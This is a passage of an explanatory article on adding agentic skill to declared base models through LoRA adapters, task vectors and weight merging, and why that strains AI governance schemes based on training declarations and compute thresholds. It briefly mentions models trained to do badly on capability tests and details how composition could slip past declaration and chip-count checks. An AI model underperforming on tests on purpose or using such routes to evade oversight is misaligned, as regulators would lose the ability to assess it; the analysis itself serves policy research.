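# Composing agentic capability from separately trained adapters and merged model weights

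## What are adapters, merged weights and training declarations?

Developers often assemble a large language model from parts trained at different times. The largest part is a general-purpose model, which takes enormous computing power to train. To this they add a smaller piece of further training that fits the model for a particular job. The addition can be stored in a separate small file, in a second copy of the model, or in another model that runs alongside it, and it can come from people who didn't build the general model. Composition means joining such parts into one working system.

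Some AI governance proposals would let companies build AI that answers questions or does one narrow job, but would forbid or closely license AI that acts on its own over many steps. To check which kind a company has built, an inspector could ask it to declare how it trained the model. This check assumes that any ability to act on its own comes from the model's declared training. If someone can train that ability separately and add it to a model whose declared training didn't include it, a truthful and complete declaration can still describe a different system from the one in use.

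### Weights and training

A neural network is mostly a set of numbers called weights, and current systems have billions or trillions of them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve a numerical score called the loss. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can simply read them afterwards. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) likens trying to read them to looking for thoughts by peering into a brain.

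In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from a fixed collection, much of it scraped from the web. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) classes this as a kind of imitation. Anything that changes the weights after that is fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example outputs, typically pairs of a prompt and a good response written by people. Good examples are hard to get in quantity. Reinforcement learning doesn't need them, because the developer supplies a reward function that scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

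The base model is the model to which separately trained parts are added. It may come straight from pre-training, or its developer may already have fine-tuned it for conversation.

### Answering and acting

Agentic skill is the learned ability to pursue a task over several steps by choosing actions, using tools and responding to results. For example, a model debugging a program might open the code, run its tests, read the failure message, change a line and run the tests again. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, which is not the case when a model simply answers a question about what a common software error means.

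Zhang and colleagues make the difference exact. In ordinary preference training, where people's ratings supply the reward, an episode starts with one prompt and ends as soon as the model has given one response. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward for that response, E[r(a)]. In agentic reinforcement learning the episode goes on. At each step t the world is in some state sₜ, of which the model sees only part. The model chooses an action aₜ, which may be plain text or may be a call to a tool such as a search engine, and the world moves to a new state that the model cannot predict with certainty. Training then maximises

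E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

the expected sum of rewards over the whole episode, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward may arrive only at the end, for instance when a program passes its tests, or in part along the way. Either way the training has to work out which of many earlier choices deserve the credit.

Agentic reinforcement learning is not the only source of agentic skill. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field into three approaches: prompting a model to use tools, which changes no weights; supervised training on tool use, which involves no reward; and reward-driven training. Zhang and colleagues regard reinforcement learning as the critical step that turns fixed, rule-of-thumb tool use into adaptive, robust behaviour. It is therefore sensible to require developers to declare agentic reinforcement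 learning, but a declaration limited to it would miss skill that a model learned by imitation.

### Adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight and leaves the developer with a second model as large as the first. An adapter avoids this. It is a small set of added weights, trained while the base model's weights stay fixed. The most widely used type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA uses

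W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA therefore has the same shape as W but takes far fewer numbers to specify. The rank r limits how much the adapter can change, and the constant α sets the strength of the change. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the base model. The method assumes that the changes a model needs for a new task are simple enough to be expressed as a product of two thin matrices.

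A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × 4096 numbers in each of A and B, for a total of 65,536, or about 0.4% of the original. At rank 64 the share is still only about 3%.

The savings on a whole model can be larger, since a developer may adapt only some of the matrices. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix at rank 4, which shrank the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They estimated that a hundred customised versions would take about 354 gigabytes of storage, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, call LoRA the standard way to fine-tune large models and note that people store, share and swap adapters with very little overhead.

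Experiments must settle whether so few numbers can hold agentic skill, but there is some reason to think they might. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in which even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

A developer can use a finished adapter in two ways. The first is to merge it into the model's weights. Since W and (α/r)BA have the same shape, the developer adds them entry by entry and saves the sum. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original, with no separate adapter file. Anyone who still has B and A can subtract (α/r)BA to recover W.

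The alternative is to keep the adapter as a separate file. The computer then passes each input through W and through the adapter, and adds the two results. The output is the same as with merged weights, apart from rounding. This suits companies that serve many customers because, as Thinking Machines explain, one server can hold a single base model and many adapters, and use them all in the same batch.

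Whether an adapter is folded into the base model's weights or kept separate doesn't affect what the model can do, but it matters a great deal for keeping a record of the model. After folding, the weights in use match no file that any training run produced. If the adapter is kept separate, the base model's file remains byte-for-byte identical to the one its developer declared.

### Task vectors and merging

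The same idea works without adapters. Write θ for all the weights of a model and θ′ for its weights after fine-tuning on some task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define the task vector as the difference:

τ = θ′ − θ.

Adding τ back at full strength gives the fine-tuned model again. τ is useful because one can also add it at a different strength λ, or add it to the weights of another model with the same architecture (the same arrangement of matrices in the same sizes). Sharing an architecture makes the addition possible but doesn't guarantee that the skill will transfer.

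Merging is the combination of several models' weights by arithmetic, with no further training. In its simplest form it is a sum of task vectors:

θ_merged = θ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ).

Each vector comes from an expert, which is a copy of the base model (or an adapter for it) trained on one domain, such as coding or tool use. The strength λ is usually chosen by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on examples held out for this purpose.

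Ilharco and colleagues tried this on image classifiers for eight tasks. Merging two experts kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy that the separate experts had on their own tasks. With all eight, the best merged model kept 91.2%. Labelling images is very different from acting over many steps, so these figures show that the arithmetic can work but are weak evidence about agents. A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to the concern about declarations. The researchers fine-tuned a text model, found 427 compatible models in a public repository, and tried adding the task vector of each to their own. The best additions raised average accuracy on four language tasks from 78.1% to 78.6%. This small gain came from training that other people had done for their own purposes.

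For any one matrix, the LoRA update (α/r)BA is the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, so it is a low-rank task vector. Merging an adapter into its base model is therefore task-vector addition with λ set to 1. Adding task vectors requires no training data and very little compute, so a developer filling in a form about the data and compute behind a model would have almost nothing to report for the step that combines two skills.

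### What a training declaration is for

A training declaration is a developer's report of the data, methods and amount of computing it used to train a model, and of the resulting weights. A model is a declared base model if an authority or inspector has received such a report on its own training run.

The case for relying on declarations of a model's history starts from the weakness of the alternatives. There is not yet a general way to read the weights directly. Developers can be asked to test what the model does, but they might train it to do badly on the test, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls making tests robust against this a very difficult open problem.

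A report is of little use if nobody can check it, and states that compete over AI have reasons to doubt each other's reports and to keep the details of their own work secret. Petrie and colleagues propose putting AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures, each with a second processor that monitors the chip and signs statements about its activity. A country could then prove that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without disclosing the exact figure. It could also give evidence of which training techniques it had or had not used. Aguirre describes a related tool, "attested training", which would produce cryptographic proof that particular code, data and computing went into a given model.

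The enclosed chips could even block risky kinds of training above a low compute limit. The choice of limit would matter a good deal for adapters, because fine-tuning generally needs far less compute than pre-training.

### What the proposals would restrict

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the worst dangers come from combining high intelligence with agency, and that harmful agency can arise from training AI to maximise reward or imitate humans. As an alternative, they propose "Scientist AI", which has one component that generates theories to explain data and another that answers questions with explicit probabilities. Its training objective would not depend on its interactions with the real world, and it could make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist, so that it has no reason to influence events through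 its predictions.

The paper is more a research plan than a draft rule. But anyone who wanted to certify a system as a Scientist AI would need to know what objective its developer trained it on, which is the sort of fact a training declaration contains.

Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for their non-agentic system. It would help human scientists, support research on safer AI, and serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm an AI agent's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The third use couples a non-agentic model to an agent. A rule against every such coupling would forbid the guardrail too, so a workable rule would have to distinguish a model that vetoes an agent's actions from one that supplies the agent's intelligence.

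Aguirre's proposal is closer to regulation. He would steer development towards "Tool AI" and away from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level intelligence. A model strong in only one of these would face no requirements before training. For a model strong in two, the developer would have to register with a national authority, and for one strong in all three, it would need prior approval of a safety and security plan. He would prohibit models that exceed 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ operations per second in use, until an international agreement lifted the cap. He notes that a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required registration above 10²⁶ operations.

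Composition matters most when it adds a third strength to a model that already has two. Before training a general, expert-level model with little autonomy, a developer would only have to register. To deploy the model, the developer would also need a safety case (a documented argument that the risk of major harm is low enough) and independent safety audits, and national authorities would have to approve both. If someone later adds the autonomy, the finished system belongs in the tier that requires approval before training, but the expensive training has already been done.

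Aguirre partly anticipates this. He counts a system as strongly autonomous if people could easily make it carry out many-step tasks, and he would relax legal liability for "passive" AI only if it stays very limited in its ability to act "even under modest modification". These criteria concern what a model could become, so a declaration of past training alone cannot show whether a model meets them. The result then depends largely on whether an adapter of a few dozen megabytes counts as a modest modification. Aguirre would leave companies, non-profit groups and government agencies to define such terms in joint standards.

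### Four routes to a combined system

Agentic skill from a separate training run could reach a declared base model by any of four routes:

1. **An adapter folded into the base.** The developer adds (α/r)BA to the base model's matrices and keeps a single set of weights, the same size as before.
2. **A task vector added to the base.** The difference comes from another model of the same architecture, often a fully fine-tuned copy of the same base, and can touch every weight.
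3. **Several experts merged.** Each expert brings one domain, and tool use may be only one among them.
4. **A part attached at run time.** This may be an adapter kept as a separate file, or a side model, which is a separate and usually smaller model that steers or directs the base model while it runs. The base model's own weights never change.

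## Can agentic skill be trained into a small adapter?

Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning with rank-1 adapters on mathematics problems. Adapters have also matched full fine-tuning in some tests on agentic tasks, but there is less evidence for these tasks, and much of it comes from imitation instead of reinforcement learning. How much of the agentic skill the adapters supplied is less clear, because the base models in these experiments already had some of it.

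### Rank-1 adapters in reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in 2025, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA did best at a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did. Using the same rate for both would put one at a disadvantage, so the team tried a range of rates in every condition and compared the best results.

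For reinforcement learning, they trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on grade-school math word problems from GSM8K and harder math problems from MATH. They avoided Qwen models because Qwen's developers had already trained them on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it difficult to see what reinforcement learning adds. The model wrote several answers to each problem and received a reward for each correct one. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, as far as anyone can tell given how noisy reinforcement learning is.

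The team then trained a Qwen3 model of similar size on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder set of problems. At the best learning rates, adapters of different ranks improved at almost the same pace as full fine-tuning, and the pattern held on unseen problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Both kinds of training also led the model to write longer solutions in which it backtracked and checked its own work. Those habits would be useful to an agent, but here the model used them within a single answer, without tools or an external environment.

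A smaller replication, mlsquare's public code repository *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, also found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning when training data were limited, and that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

### How much information a reward carries

Thinking Machines had expected this result because of how little a reward tells the model. In supervised fine-tuning, every token (a word or part of a word) in the example answer is something to learn from. In reinforcement learning an answer may run to thousands of tokens and receive one score at the end. If the score is simply right or wrong, it carries at most one bit of information. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers to each, so the rewards could supply about

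10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits.

A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights. Earlier research found that neural networks can store around 2 bits per weight. At that rate, the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, almost nineteen times as much information as the rewards could supply.

The argument can be made more exact. The method used here, called policy gradient, changes the weights by an amount G = S × Adv. S is the direction that would make the model's own answer more likely, and Adv, the advantage, is how much better than average that answer scored. The model and its answer determine S, whatever the task rewards. Only Adv depends on the reward function R, so the information that G carries about R can't exceed the information in Adv:

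I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv) ≤ log₂ B,

where B is the number of different values Adv can take. Neither the length of the episode nor the size of the model appears in this limit.

An agent might make hundreds of tool calls while repairing a program, but if its only reward is whether the program passes its tests, the episode still supplies about one bit of information. By this reasoning, an adapter for agentic skill wouldn't need to be much larger than one for mathematics. Thinking Machines similarly predicts that the 5.3 million bits from the 5.3 million episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, should fit in a low-rank adapter.

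The argument has a few gaps. Rewards given partway through a task would supply more bits, as would methods that also train the model to predict how its environment will respond. Thinking Machines says its estimate may hold only for policy-gradient methods. Even if an adapter has enough room for the information, training may not find the right weights. The calculation also counts only what the reward adds, which may be a small part of what the task requires if the base model already has the rest.

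### Where adapters fall short

Supervised training on large datasets can exceed an adapter's capacity. In the Thinking Machines experiments, low-rank adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning up to a point that depended on their rank, then learned more slowly. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of code and mathematics in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pre-training. Teaching agentic skill from a very large collection of demonstrations might therefore require a high rank.

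Large batches, meaning many examples processed before each weight update, also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. Raising the rank didn't help. Since both methods did best with small batches, this may not matter much in practice.

The choice of matrices to adapt matters more. A language model alternates between attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, and feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. Adapters placed only on the attention layers did clearly worse than feed-forward adapters with about as many weights. For example, a rank-128 feed-forward adapter with 0.24 billion weights beat a rank-256 attention adapter with 0.25 billion. The result also held for reinforcement learning on MATH. Adapters that cover every layer can be large. At rank 256, one for Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion weights, about 9% as many as the model.

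Training an adapter also takes more computing than its file size suggests. For an N by N weight matrix W, full fine-tuning takes about N² multiply-and-add operations to process an input and another 2N² to work out the corrections. LoRA skips the N² operations that would correct W and adds 6Nr for the two thin matrices, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr. For the earlier example of a rank-8 adapter to a 4096 by 4096 matrix, that is about 67% of the operations in full fine-tuning. LoRA reduces the hardware needed by much more. Full fine-tuning has to keep extra numbers in memory for every weight and usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model, whereas LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. Under a reporting threshold based on operations, an adapter run would therefore count much like a full fine-tuning run of the same length, but it could easily fall below a threshold based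 on the number of chips.

### Training with thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, wanted to know how much smaller an adapter could get. Ordinary LoRA can't shrink below rank 1, which for an 8-billion-weight model still means millions of numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which picks out the directions in which W acts most strongly. P₁ to Pᵤ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable number.

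Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer with others to the same problem, raised its accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes) and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

The headline gain of fifteen points depends on the baseline. Elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues use a baseline from another study, in which the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K. Compared with that, their 91.8% with 13 trained numbers is a gain of under four points. Their harder tests are better evidence. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, the untrained model scored 40.3%, the version with 13 trained numbers 50.1%, the version with 196 numbers 53.2%, and the fully fine-tuned model 55.2%. Training 13 numbers therefore achieved about two-thirds of the gain from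 full fine-tuning, and training 196 achieved 87% of it.

Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues think this is because a demonstration doesn't show which of its parts matter. The solution method, wording and layout all count equally towards the loss, so the model has to store a lot of detail that doesn't help it get the answer right. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers of its own, and irrelevant features appear in both good and bad ones. The effects of these features tend to cancel, while the effects of features that go with high rewards add up.

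Morris and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend beyond mathematics. Even so, the findings are a problem for any rule that judges a modification by its size. A regulator deciding whether a change to a model was "modest", to use Aguirre's word, could learn very little about how much the model's abilities had changed from the number of altered weights or the size of the file.

### From mathematics to multi-step tasks

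*Behavior Quotient Learning for Low-Rank Adaptation of LLM Agents* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on two tests of agentic skill. In AppWorld, the agent carries out requests in simulated applications, and a program checks whether the applications end up in the right state. In BrowseComp-Plus, the agent answers difficult questions by repeatedly searching a fixed collection of documents and combining the evidence.

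The researchers at Alibaba Cloud trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, by supervised fine-tuning on records of successful attempts. The scores below are percentages of AppWorld tasks completed and of BrowseComp-Plus questions answered correctly. AppWorld has two test sets, Test-N and the harder Test-C. The researchers ran BrowseComp-Plus with a search engine that matches keywords and with one that matches meanings.

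| Test | Model | Untrained | Plain LoRA | BQ-LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Test-N | 4B | 28.0 | 53.0 | 58.9 | 58.3 |
| AppWorld, Test-N | 9B | 36.3 | 60.7 | 68.5 | 69.6 |
| AppWorld, Test-C | 4B | 12.0 | 35.5 | 43.7 | 40.3 |
| AppWorld, Test-C | 9B | 23.0 | 45.1 | 53.0 | 49.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, keyword search | 4B | 20.0 | 20.7 | 28.7 | 26.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, keyword search | 9B | 24.0 | 26.0 | 32.7 | 30.0 |
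| BrowseComp-Plus, search by meaning | 4B | 36.7 | 40.0 | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, search by meaning | 9B | 44.7 | 46.0 | 51.3 | 49.3 |

On AppWorld, plain LoRA achieved 73% to 83% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The adapted models also took fewer steps. On Test-N, the smaller model's average fell from 31 steps per task to 18. On BrowseComp-Plus, plain LoRA achieved only 11% to 45% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

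Many demonstrations teach nearly the same thing and crowd out rarer lessons, so BQ-LoRA, the researchers' own method for training an adapter, gives less weight to demonstrations whose effects are common. It estimates these effects by how training on each demonstration would shift the model's decisions at a fixed set of points. If the combined update is too complex for the adapter's rank, the method looks for a simpler update that stays close to it in the weights and also preserves those decisions. BQ-LoRA beat full fine-tuning in seven of the eight comparisons. It still produces a single ordinary adapter of the rank chosen at the start, which suggests that plain LoRA fell behind because it used its capacity badly, not because it had too little.

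The small lead over full fine-tuning is less certain. Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, which can change the result when the methods are close. Alderete and colleagues found an example in a much simpler task, labelling prompts as safe or unsafe with models of 400 million weights. Full fine-tuning led LoRA by two to three points at the learning rates they had fixed in advance. When they used the same search to choose both methods' learning rates on one of the two models, the methods performed equally well.

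These results show that an adapter can improve an agent substantially without reinforcement learning. They don't test the prediction that a reward-trained agent would need only a tiny adapter. Most direct comparisons between adapters and full fine-tuning under reinforcement learning involve mathematics. *SRPO* (2026), for instance, describes a method in which a model reflects on its own failed attempts, and applies it to competition mathematics and to WebShop, a simulated shopping site. A rank-128 adapter trained with this method reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy, but that figure is for mathematics, not WebShop.

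Other work on tool use also favours adapters. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, to call tools. Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA gave the best results in 15 of 18 settings where the test resembled the training data, ahead of GRPO and of supervised training followed by GRPO. When the test came from a different dataset, GRPO did best in 29 of 54 settings, but its average lead over supervised training was less than a point. LoRA also outperformed full fine-tuning, which Laskar and colleagues attribute to LoRA better preserving "pretrained agentic behavior". Imitation can evidently teach a model to call tools well, though this is only part of finishing a long task.

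An adapter can also leave more of the base model's other abilities intact, which matters when adding agentic skill to a model that is already knowledgeable. *Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026) describes an agent that decides what information to look up before answering a question about an image. LoRA and full fine-tuning produced comparably good planners, but the fully fine-tuned model could no longer answer ordinary questions about images properly, while the LoRA model still could. The researchers suspect that full fine-tuning tied the model too closely to its planning instructions.

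Training everything into one adapter has a drawback, though, because LoRA applies the same change BA to every token, whether the model is reasoning or writing a tool call. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) reports that the two interfere when trained together, because their tokens pull the weights in different directions. The paper proposes DART, which gives reasoning and tool use separate low-rank parts. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on BrowseComp-Plus, DART beat both plain LoRA and full fine-tuning with each model and search engine. Separate adapters may also do well across several subjects. In a five-domain comparison discussed under "Does separate training match joint training?", LoRA experts came within 1.4 points of full fine-tuning.

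### Adapters on very large models

Reinforcement learning with adapters already works on the largest base models, which few organisations can afford to train and which would worry a regulator most. *Macaron-V1* (2026), a paper on a family of models from the company Mind Lab, mentions a run on Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion weights, using 64 Nvidia H800 chips. According to Cheng, in *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1*, the run came close to the results of full training with about a tenth of the usual chips. That ratio is consistent with Thinking Machines' account of how much memory full fine-tuning needs. The task was countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so the run is stronger evidence that adapter training is technically feasible at this scale than that it can teach agentic skill.

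The same is true of a later run on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. LMSYS (2026) reports that twelve hours of reinforcement learning with LoRA raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 43.3% to 76.7%.

Mind Lab's largest released model, Macaron-V1-Venti, combines four adapters of about a billion weights each with GLM-5.2, a base model with 744 billion weights that Mind Lab left unchanged. There is one adapter each for conversation, agentic work, coding and building user interfaces. Together they add about half a percent to the number of weights. According to vLLM's *Macaron-V1-Coding-Venti* guide, Mind Lab has also released a version with the coding adapter merged into the base model.

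The merged model scored 87.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and 58.4% on DeepSWE, which tests software engineering. SemiAnalysis lists the developer's scores for the base model, GLM-5.2, as 81.0% or 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, depending on the software that connects the model to the computer, and 46.2% on DeepSWE 1.1. An adapter with roughly one weight for every 744 in the base thus seems to have added five to seven points on Terminal-Bench and perhaps twelve on DeepSWE. But the two companies reported these scores themselves, and the test versions and surrounding software may differ.

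A smaller related model allows a more direct comparison. MindLab Research's *Macaron-V1-Tall* model card lists Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the base, with four adapters of rank 64. FriendliAI's *Macaron-V1-Tall* page reproduces scores in which the combined system beat its base on all seven tests, including by 3.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (56.2% against 52.5%) and by 25.4 on a test of building interfaces. According to the page, the two systems also differ in how they route requests and possibly in their surrounding software, so the adapters may not account for all of the improvement. Neither comparison includes a fully fine-tuned version of the base.

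### Was the skill already in the base model?

GLM-5.2 could complete four out of five Terminal-Bench tasks before Mind Lab added its adapter. Zhou and colleagues' 9-billion-weight model could complete more than a third of the tasks in AppWorld's Test-N without further training. In both cases the adapter improved an existing agent, which is easier than turning a model that isn't an agent into one.

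The TinyLoRA results support the same conclusion. Twenty-six bytes can't hold a method for solving word problems, so most of what the model needed must have been in its weights already. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may have had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, such as by writing longer solutions. They also found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get near their best performance, as one would expect if larger models have more to draw on. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pre-training. Morris and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Rajani and others as part of the evidence that reinforcement learning generally amplifies the base model's existing abilities instead of adding new ones.

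The usual way to test this is with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A base model that succeeds 2% of the time seems incapable when tested on one attempt, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises its single-attempt success rate to 60%, it has made a good answer far more likely, but the base model could already produce one. If the trained model solves problems that the base model never solves in any practical number of attempts, that is evidence of a new ability.

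Thinking Machines points out that a model learns nothing from reinforcement learning if it never earns a reward, because every answer scores the same and the advantage is always zero. The MATH run used 10,000 problems, with 32 answers to each. If the starting model had solved each problem once in a thousand attempts, about 315 problems (3%) would have produced at least one correct answer to learn from. At one success in a million attempts, the expected number would be below one. A successful run that rewards only the final result is therefore good evidence that the starting model could sometimes do at least part of the task.

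Training may still take a model beyond its base, because after each round the model generates new attempts with its improved weights. Learning to do easier tasks can bring harder ones within reach, and attempts at those then begin to earn rewards. After a long enough run, the model could complete tasks that the original would practically never have completed.

The effect is especially strong for agents because small errors build up over many steps. If a task has twenty steps and all of them must go right, an agent that gets each step right half the time will finish about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82% of the time. Real agents can often notice and repair their mistakes, so the numbers would be less extreme in practice, but the same training run could still both make single steps more reliable and give the agent a new ability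 to finish whole tasks.

A high pass@k is also less useful for agentic tasks than for math problems. A developer who can check answers automatically can generate 256 solutions and keep a correct one. An agent that pays the wrong supplier or deletes the wrong file may not get a second attempt. An adapter that only raises the success rate on the first attempt can therefore make a model reliable enough for people to trust it with a task.

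If reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing ability, a developer could truthfully say that a base model had no agentic training and still be wrong to call it non-agentic. The model would have gained the ability in pre-training, and a short training run on an adapter would be enough to make it usable. An inspector would therefore learn more by testing the base model with tools, giving it many attempts at each task and perhaps fine-tuning it lightly, than by reading how its developer trained it.

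If longer training does create new ability, the label could have been accurate when the developer applied it. The skill would then come from the adapter's training run, and an inspector would need a record of that run to know about it. That run would probably be long, so it would use more computing and there would be more to declare.

Imitation weakens that last safeguard, because a base model can learn from demonstrations of a task even if it has never succeeded at it. The demonstrations may come from people or from another model that already has the skill. Zhou and colleagues obtained their large gains on AppWorld this way, but their models already had some agentic skill. To test whether an adapter could produce similar gains in a model with almost none, researchers would need a capable base model whose developer deliberately excluded agentic examples from its training.

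## Can a skill be moved to another model by adding weight differences?

Developers normally train an adapter on the base model that will use it. Adding a task vector can instead transfer a skill to a model that was not trained for it. This has worked well for reasoning and instruction following when the two models were closely related. There is less evidence for agentic skills. In the most direct test, which used small models and simulated tools, adding the vector raised the task completion rate from about a fifth to just under a third.

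### Adding, subtracting and drawing analogies

Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced task vectors in 2022, used them to remove behaviour as well as to add skills. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The original model's toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and it predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the rate at 4.8%, so the effect depended on the vector's direction.

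They also built vectors by analogy. If task A is to task B as task C is to task D, then

τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A).

Suppose a developer has Amazon reviews labelled as positive or negative, but only unlabelled reviews from Yelp. The developer fine-tunes one model to label the Amazon reviews and two others to predict review text, one on Amazon and one on Yelp. Subtracting the Amazon text model's weights from the Yelp text model's weights gives a difference that represents the change in language, and the developer adds this difference to the labelling model. With the smallest model tested, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9% without using any labelled Yelp reviews. A model trained on labelled Yelp reviews reached 91.1%. Later work uses the same method to move skills learned through reinforcement learning.

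A model with only two weights is enough to show how the arithmetic works and how it can fail. Let the model multiply its input x by a and then by b, so that its output is abx. The base model has weights (2, 3) and outputs 6x. Fine-tuning on a new task changes the weights to (2, 4), which gives 8x. The task vector is

τ = (2, 4) − (2, 3) = (0, 1).

Someone else has fine-tuned the same base for another purpose, producing a model with weights (2.1, 3) that outputs 6.3x. Adding τ gives (2.1, 4), which outputs 8.4x. The vector added 2x to the base model's output and 2.1x to the fine-tuned model's, so the skill transferred almost unchanged.

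A third developer trains a model from scratch and gets weights (6, 1). It also outputs 6x, so its behaviour is identical to the base model's. But adding τ gives (6, 2), which outputs 12x. The vector adds 6x instead of the intended 2x because the two models compute the same function with different weights.

### Why ancestry matters

Large networks have far more of this freedom. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) explains one form of it. The units in a layer have no natural order. If P is a matrix that reorders them, a developer can replace the layer's weights W₁ with PW₁ and the next layer's weights W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, and the network will compute the same function. (Any constants the layer adds need the same reordering.) Even a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. Models trained from different random starting points are unlikely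 to end up with the same one, so a vector from one may change the wrong units in the other. Models fine-tuned from the same base start with their units in the same order, and light fine-tuning rarely changes it.

Researchers often check whether two models are compatible by looking at the weights on the straight line between them. If the loss stays low all the way along, the models have linear mode connectivity:

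L(tθ_A + (1 − t)θ_B) ≤ max(L(θ_A), L(θ_B)) + ε, for every t from 0 to 1,

where L is the loss and ε is a small number. In the two-weight example, (2, 3) and (6, 1) both output 6x, but the point halfway between them is (4, 2), which outputs 8x. They fail the test. The base model and its relative pass, since the point halfway between them outputs 6.15x.

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, argue from this property that a vector taken from two related models should be safe to add to a third. Their claim goes further than the inequality, which covers only points between the two original models. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that when a model receives two task vectors, its internal features are roughly the sum of the features each vector would produce alone. This helps explain why one skill can survive the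 addition of another, at least among models fine-tuned from the same base.

Ilharco and colleagues worked only with models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights. This is a real restriction, but popular base models have many fine-tuned versions. By late 2022, the team counted more than 3,000 public models fine-tuned from a single version of BERT, a text model from Google.

### What reinforcement learning adds

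Zbeeb and colleagues applied the arithmetic to reasoning. They took two public Qwen2.5 models that had the same starting weights and had learned from the same GSM8K word problems, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by GRPO, and defined the reasoning vector as

v = θ_GRPO − θ_SFT.

The subtraction should cancel what both models learned about the problems and leave what reinforcement learning added. The paper is inconsistent about whether GRPO training began from the original model or from the supervised one. If it began from the original, v is the GRPO task vector minus the supervised task vector, so adding v to a third model also subtracts the effect of supervised training that the model may never have had.

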